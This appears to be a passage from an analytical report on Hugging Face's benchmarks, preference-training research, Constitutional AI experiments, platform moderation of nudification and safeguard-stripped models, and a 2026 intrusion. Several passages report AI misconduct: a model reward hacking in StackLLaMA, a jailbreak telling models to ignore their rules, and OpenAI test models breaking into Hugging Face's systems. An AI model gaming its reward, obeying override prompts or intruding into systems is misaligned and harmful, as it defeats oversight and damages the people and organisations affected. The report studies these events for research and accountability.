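Some users were angry, and one replied that there was now nowhere to compare his own models with the official figures. The first replacement burtenshaw recommended was Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* showed that the Arena favored a few companies, which could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. One company tested 27 versions. The Arena also showed closed models to voters more often than open ones.

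In February 2026, Hugging Face returned to ranking models with a system that collects other people's scores. According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026), any user can submit a result for any model, and the Hub shows it on the model's page and the benchmark's leaderboard, with a record of every change. The model's author can hide a result, which is a strange rule because authors have the most reason to hide poor scores. Hugging Face admits in *Community Evals* (2026) that the system won't stop developers from training on test questions or make benchmark scores match real performance.

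Those problems have grown since 2023. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), a research group that Hugging Face hosts with the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI, examined 60 benchmarks that major developers use. It found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, meaning the top models score too close together, and too near the maximum, for the test to separate them. Different scoring programs still produce different results, according to *Every Eval Ever* (2026).

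None of the six tests from 2024 measured whether a model would refuse a harmful request. Hugging Face mostly left safety testing to partners, whose leaderboards it announced on the blog early that year. One ranked models on toxicity, privacy and similar risks, and another on how well they resisted hostile prompts. In the Chatbot Guardrails Arena, built with the start-up Lighthouz AI, visitors tried to get customers' data out of two anonymous bank chatbots and voted for the more secure one.

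### Training a model on preferences

The blog's best-known explanation of how developers make a model helpful and safe came out on 9 December 2022, nine days after ChatGPT. Lambert (2022), in *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, and his co-authors divided the method into three steps:

1. Train a language model on a very large amount of text.
2. Ask people to compare the model's answers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences as a score.
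3. Let the first model write new answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the first model so that it earns higher scores.

The third step needs a brake, because the language model may find nonsense that the reward model happens to like. Developers therefore subtract a penalty:

reward = score − λ × drift

Drift measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and λ sets the weight given to drift. Hugging Face ran into the problem in "StackLLaMA" (2023), a guide to training LLaMA on questions and answers from the Stack Exchange websites. Answers with code tended to get more votes there, so the reward model gave code higher scores. In one run, the language model learned to print the marks that open a code block repeatedly.

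There is no good count of the explainer's readers, but volunteers translated it into Chinese and Vietnamese, and its lead author later wrote a book on the subject, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025).

In 2023 researchers at Stanford published a simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model. It trains on pairs of answers and minimises:

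loss = −log σ(β × [log(p₁/q₁) − log(p₂/q₂)])

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the model being trained gives the preferred and the rejected answer, and q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that the original model gave them. β controls the strength of the comparison, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one. Hugging Face soon added DPO to its software, and several of its later experiments depend on DPO.

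### Constitutional AI with open models

Having people compare model answers is expensive. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model instead criticises its own answers using a written list of principles. Shengyi Huang and six colleagues applied this method to open models in Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) and released their code and data.

The team started with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chat model with few safeguards, and Anthropic's collection of prompts meant to provoke bad answers. In their example, someone asks how to steal an iPhone from a shop and the model gives suggestions. The program then prompts the same model to criticise its answer by one of the principles, such as whether the answer encourages anything illegal, and then to revise it without the harmful part. The model sometimes missed the problem or began its revision with a phrase like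 "sure, here is a revised response", so the team added worked examples to the prompt.

The team ran about 42,600 prompts through this process. It trained the new model to imitate the revised answers from half of them, mixed with ordinary helpful conversations so that the model would stay useful. It used the other half for DPO, with the revised answer as preferred and the original as rejected.

The team checked helpfulness with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores a model's answers out of 10. Adding some of the new data raised the score from about 6.25 to 6.38. The team warned that the gain was probably because Mistral's chat model, which had written the answers in the new data, was already good.

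To test safety, the team used ten harmful prompts held out of the training data. The new model avoided a harmful answer on all ten, compared with five for a model trained without the revised answers. When the team added a well-known jailbreak, a text that tells the model to ignore its rules, the scores fell to five and one. Instructing the ordinary model to behave well did not help, as it scored four.

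The improvement is probably real, but ten prompts make a very small test. A model that fails on 30% of harmful requests would still get a perfect score in about one of every 35 such tests. The prompts also came from the same collection as the training data, and real users can keep trying after a refusal. Hugging Face fairly called this part of the work "vibes based evaluation".

The team then changed two principles so that the model would refuse sarcastically, like xAI's chatbot Grok. This version did better against the jailbreak, scoring nine out of ten after DPO, but the team found the DPO version too snarky and recommended the one without DPO. The method can fail. In one published sample, a user asks whether morning or night is better for robbing a convenience store, and the model mocks the user and then answers the question.

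Two outside projects used the public recipe. Moodley and Kapros (2025), in *Training a Constitutional AI model using Hugging Face*, followed it to test other constitutions, working four or five hours a week for a month. *Contextual Constitutional AI* used 3,000 of the recipe's prompts for each stage of training. The method may not work equally well on every model. Menke and Tan, in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, had four small models without safeguards criticise their own answers. This greatly reduced harm in the two based on Llama, but the other two had trouble recognising harmful answers.

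### What open replication achieved

Much of the blog's other research tries to rebuild something that a large laboratory has kept partly or wholly private. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from October 2023, was an early success. After a few hours of direct preference optimization (DPO), it scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, while Meta's chat model, which has ten times as many parameters, scored 6.86. But GPT-4 had supplied both the preferences used in training and the benchmark scores, so Zephyr may partly have learned to produce answers that GPT-4 rates highly. The team had also removed some safety-related answers from the training data because this raised the score, and it warned that the model would probably produce harmful text on request.

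"The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO" (2023) reproduced the training curves of a 2019 OpenAI program. It found that two popular software libraries implement the same training algorithm slightly differently, and that the difference is enough to make training less stable. Published descriptions of a method usually omit such details.

FineWeb (2024) did something similar for training data. The team filtered 15 trillion tokens of text from the web and trained small models on different versions to see which filters helped. Removing duplicates across the whole collection gave worse results than removing them within each snapshot of the web. This is probably the most useful of the replications, since most developers of open-weight models keep their data private.

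Safety data were harder to find. A 2023 post on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) pointed out that no open dataset covered attempts to make a model write malicious code.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 without the data or training code, and Hugging Face started Open-R1 to recreate them. By May the team had published 350,000 solutions generated by R1, along with a small model trained on those solutions that roughly matched DeepSeek's own small version of R1. That was the first of three planned steps. The other two were to reproduce the reinforcement learning that had taught R1 to reason, which the project didn't do at R1's scale.

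Open Deep Research, from February 2025, was a 24-hour attempt to copy an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports. Hugging Face's version scored 55% on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need browsing and other tools, while OpenAI's agent scored 67%. The code for Hugging Face's version was open, but it used OpenAI's o1 model, so anyone who wanted the same result still had to pay OpenAI.

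### Measuring energy, companionship and bias

In 2023, Luccioni and colleagues generated about 96,000 pictures of people with three image models and found that all three overrepresented white people and men.

Luccioni also helped create the AI Energy Score, which Hugging Face launched with Salesforce and other partners in February 2025. The team gives each model 1,000 prompts per task on the same kind of Nvidia chip, measures the chip's electricity use and awards one to five stars. The first release covered 166 models and ten tasks.

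In a second round of tests in December 2025, covering 40 open models, reasoning used about 30 times as much energy on average as answering without it, because a reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. One version of Microsoft's Phi-4 used about 18 watt-hours for 1,000 prompts with reasoning off and roughly 9,500 with it on. These figures are useful for comparing models, but a commercial service may use much less energy per answer because it handles many requests at once. Companies with closed models can run the test themselves and submit the results, but outsiders can't repeat it.

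INTIMA, from August 2025, measures whether chatbots encourage people to treat them as companions. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite took 31 kinds of behaviour, such as naming a chatbot or confiding in it, from psychological research and users' online posts about their chatbots. They turned these into 368 prompts and gave them to Google's Gemma-3, Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude-4. Another language model then sorted the replies by whether they encouraged companionship, kept a boundary or did neither.

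All four models encouraged companionship much more often than they kept a boundary, though they differed in which boundaries they kept. The prompts are public, so a developer can run them on a new model to see whether it behaves differently. But each prompt gets a single reply, while attachment to a chatbot presumably grows over weeks of conversation. Researchers would have to follow real users to find out whether these replies harm anyone.

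## What has been observed on the platform

Each of Hugging Face's tests examines a single model. The Hub provides another kind of evidence, because outsiders can compare what they find there with what the company promised to do.

### The safeguards of 2023

Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, titled "Ethical Openness at Hugging Face", is the fullest statement of those promises. Solaiman and her co-authors described several controls that fall short of deleting a model:

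- Community reports: any logged-in user can flag a model, dataset, Space or discussion. This opens a conversation on its page, where the owner and Hugging Face's staff can respond.
- Content tags: a "Not For All Audiences" tag puts a warning in front of violent or sexual material. Visitors can click past it.
- Gated access: the company can ask an owner to make people accept terms or request permission before they download.
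- Moderation: staff watch the discussion boards. If users flag a model as high risk, staff can also make it less visible, ask the owner to make it private or disable access.

Most of these controls depend on the owner's cooperation. Hugging Face asks owners to make "reasonable efforts" to deal with reports, and a content tag proposed by someone else needs the owner's approval. This approach is sensible when a researcher's model turns out to be biased, but it works badly when the owner uploaded the model to harm someone.

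That spring, the company also issued ethical guidelines for Diffusers, a software library for running image generators. It asked developers to anticipate harm and pointed them to safety features such as a checker that blocks explicit pictures. Hugging Face and two partners also commissioned an outside audit of safetensors, a file format that stores model weights without the executable code that older model files can contain. The auditors found no critical flaw.

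### Sexual images of real people

In July 2025 the technology news site 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that the Hub had more than 5,000 image models designed to reproduce the likeness of real people. According to the article, users had copied them from Civitai, another model-sharing site, which banned such models that May under pressure from payment processors. Most were of female celebrities, and 404 Media had earlier found people using models of this kind to make sexual images without consent. A few probably had other purposes, since two were of Vladimir Putin. The 5,000 figure includes models regardless of how people used them, and nobody knows how many were used to make pornography.

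The uploaders gave the models generic names, so visitors couldn't tell from the page what the models were for. Community reports are of little use here because users can't flag a model if they don't recognise its purpose.

Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual content "created without explicit consent", but 404 Media found nothing in it that explicitly forbids models of real people. The company had removed such models before, though. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that a co-founder took down a model of the Chinese president, partly because the terms of use prohibit impersonation without consent, while similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. The company seems to have applied its impersonation rule unevenly.

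A week later, the AI news site Transformer found models that clearly broke the policy. Their file names or descriptions showed that they were for pornography of particular women, and one used a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* includes a reply from Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, who said staff were always working to identify forbidden content and asked people to report it. Transformer had sent Hugging Face links to every model in the article. The company removed some and left others up, and did not ban the users who had uploaded the most.

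Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* returned to the subject in June 2026. The 2025 model that imitated the actress was gone, and so was some or all of the other material from the users in the first investigation. Most of their accounts seemed to remain. Another user had uploaded more than a dozen models for making sexual images of people in or around politics, including sitting members of Congress. Hugging Face did not comment before publication.

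Journalists went looking for offending models, so their reports can't show what share of the Hub's roughly 3 million models is harmful, though it is presumably very small. The reports are better evidence of how the company responds once it knows about a particular model. Hugging Face had argued in its reply to the NTIA that a platform can make a bad model much harder to get, but in these cases it used that power only partly, even when it had a list of the models' addresses.

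### The AI Forensics audit

Those investigations were mostly about files that people download and run themselves, which takes some skill. A Space needs none, and it often runs on Hugging Face's own machines. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, an audit for the European non-profit AI Forensics, studied Spaces in three ways:

| Question | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do Spaces have safeguards? | An AI model read the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video | 3% checked their output, and none checked the user's text or picture |
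| Will the models behind them undress someone? | The researchers gave nine leading image-editing models one plain request and an AI-generated picture of a woman | Seven complied |
| Do people ask for this? | The researchers ran their own image-editing Spaces for a week and logged the requests | 73% of 1,081 requests were sexual |

The researchers' own Spaces never produced an image and showed every user an error message. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 95% of those people were women. About 6.7% of the sexual requests, or roughly 50, targeted a minor. Recognisable people appeared in only 3.6% of requests, so by focusing on celebrities and politicians, the press may overlook most of the people affected.

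The share of Spaces with a check is one of the less certain results. In a letter that the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published two days after the audit, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote that the code of nearly 500 Spaces was examined. That means only about 15 had any check. GLM-5.2, the AI model that read the code, could have missed a few checks, and with so few found, a few mistakes would change the percentage a lot. Reading the code also would not reveal a filter inside an outside service that a Space calls. Still, even if the true figure were three times as high, more than 90% of the Spaces would have no check of their own.

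The test of nine models shows that a user could easily get such an image from the Hub's highest-ranked models, but it doesn't give a rate for image models in general.

The 73% figure calls for the most caution. The researchers used another AI model, Google's Gemma 4, to sort the requests and checked a subset by hand, but they published no error rate. To protect privacy, they recorded nothing that could identify a user, so they can't say how many people sent the 1,081 requests. They removed duplicates, but someone who got an error message may have reworded the request and tried again. They also couldn't tell how many of the people in the pictures were real.

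The 73% figure may not be a lower bound for Spaces of this kind, although Bouchaud and Semenzin call it one because they had not advertised theirs for adult content. Stan (2026) points out in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that mainstream services such as ChatGPT and Gemini refuse these requests. People who want such pictures therefore have more reason to come to the Hub than people who want to remove a background, which they can do almost anywhere.

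In a way, the audit also supports the case for openness. The researchers could examine hundreds of Spaces because the code was public, and they used open-weight models to do it. A closed platform would have been much harder to audit from outside.

### The company's reply and the law

According to Hassan's letter, Hugging Face told the magazine *Wired* that it acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and was working on the problem. The company also said that it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform. Hassan asked what the company had tried, what had prevented it and how many Spaces it had removed, and gave it until 20 August to answer.

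The technical objection has some merit. Each Space is a separate program whose author decides which inputs it accepts and which outputs it returns, so one filter may not suit them all. Paul Bouchaud, the audit's lead researcher, disagreed and said the platform could easily filter both. Europa Press' *Hugging Face apenas frena los 'deepfakes' que desnudan a mujeres y menores* (2026) reports that his group recommended central filters for text, uploaded pictures and generated images, so that protection would no longer depend on each developer.

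A week after publication, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and identifies those that can produce such images, according to an update on its project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). Hugging Face could run a similar test on popular Spaces and restrict or disable those that fail, both steps it had already listed in 2023. This wouldn't require the company to filter every request, which the prototype doesn't prove it could do.

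Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's High Commissioner for Children referred the audit's findings to the European Commission, the French police's reporting service for illegal online content, and the country's media regulator.

The European Parliament approved a ban on "nudifier" systems on 16 June 2026, as part of a package of changes to the AI Act. According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, the ban covers AI systems designed to make non-consensual intimate images and systems without reasonable safeguards against making them. It was due to apply from 2 December 2026, but the Council of the EU still had to adopt the package when they wrote in July, so their account doesn't establish that the ban is now in force.

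Stan argues that a ban on apps would miss tools that people can use directly on Hugging Face. The clause about missing safeguards could well cover a Space that digitally undresses people on request. It is less clear whether responsibility would fall on the company that trained the model, the user who built the Space or Hugging Face, which runs it.

### Models with their safeguards removed

In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported for Transformer in November that the Hub still had thousands of models whose safeguards users had removed. Whether such a model breaks the content policy depends on what it is for. The policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, and a model that has merely stopped refusing requests may not be designed for any of these.

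People who defend such models say that removing the safeguards only makes a model answer what someone asks. Hugging Face seems somewhat sympathetic to this view, since its help page for authors cites a guide to one removal technique as an example of a suitable article. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that making the resulting models available to everyone was a different matter. He is probably right that convenience matters, because many people who would never retrain a model can download one.

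In October, Hugging Face removed a model whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. Others with similar descriptions stayed up, and the company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. If the policy relies on descriptions, uploaders can get around it by writing blander ones. A policy based on what models can do would also catch models that security researchers use and ordinary base models, which developers often publish before any safety training. A workable rule might combine the two, with gated access for the most capable models whatever their owners call them, but Hugging Face would then have to test models itself.

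### The July 2026 disclosure

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose models were responsible. Much of the interest in the post came from its account of the investigation.

The staff had a record of more than 17,000 events and wanted to use AI models to work out what had happened. They first tried leading commercial models through APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on their own machines. They estimated that AI did in hours work that would usually take days. The attack data and the credentials in it also never left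 the company.

Hugging Face advised other organisations to choose and vet a capable model they can run themselves before they need one. It added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was sending its feedback to the providers.

The incident supports the case for openness in two ways. The company could keep working when its suppliers' models refused to help, much as its staff had recommended in April. It could also keep stolen passwords and similar secrets off another company's servers, which would have been an advantage even if those models had helped.

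But an attacker can run GLM-5.2 too. The providers could also address the refusals without releasing any weights, by verifying security teams in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them. The episode doesn't justify models with their safeguards removed either, since the disclosure names Z.ai's own release of GLM-5.2, which complied well enough.

The attacking models were OpenAI's, which complicated the usual argument about open and closed weights. Closed weights had not prevented the attack, but OpenAI could at least stop its own test, which no developer can do once strangers have the weights. The political reaction was mainly about OpenAI's conduct. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions and called it reckless to have continued testing after the behaviour came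 to light.

One incident can show that safeguards sometimes block legitimate defensive work and that an open-weight model can be a practical substitute, but not how often either happens. Hugging Face did not name the hosted models it tried or publish the refused requests, so others can't repeat the comparison or check whether rewording a request would have worked. Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because its staff run large models for a living. In the comments on the post, one reader asked whether a smaller organisation could do the same, and another replied that four of Nvidia's desktop AI computers would be enough. To learn whether open weights help defenders more than attackers, researchers would need comparable records from many intrusions, including which models each side used.

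### Counting downloads

Hugging Face also publishes statistics about the whole Hub. These have become some of its most useful publications on the open-model economy because they draw on records that only the company has.

A three-part series in January and February 2026, beginning with "One Year Since the 'DeepSeek Moment'", followed Chinese developers after DeepSeek released R1. Baidu went from no releases on the Hub in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and ByteDance and Tencent each released eight or nine times as much as before. The series argued that R1 had made open release the normal strategy for Chinese companies. These increases fit that explanation, but rising investment in AI would also have produced more models.

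"State of Open Source on Hugging Face: Spring 2026" reported that Chinese models accounted for about 41% of downloads over the previous year, more than American models. It also found that some 200 models received about half of all downloads, and that around half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads each.

Release counts are fairly solid evidence of what companies publish, but downloads are a weak measure of what people use. This is partly because Hugging Face counts requests for a particular file, usually the small one that describes the model's configuration, and a program can request that file every time it starts. A developer's automated test that fetches a model 1,000 times a day would add about 30,000 downloads in a month, even if nobody reads the output, while a bank that downloads another model once and uses it to answer a million customers would add one.

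This favours small models that programmers build into other software, and it makes comparisons between countries unreliable if their developers publish different kinds of models. Downloads from other sites aren't counted, which matters especially for Chinese models. China has blocked the Hub, as 404 Media noted in its report on the Xi Jinping models, and developers there can get models elsewhere. China's share of worldwide use could therefore be higher or lower than 41%.

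Download counts are an even weaker measure of misuse. A Space may download its model only at startup and then serve thousands of visitors, so requests like those AI Forensics logged would hardly affect the count.
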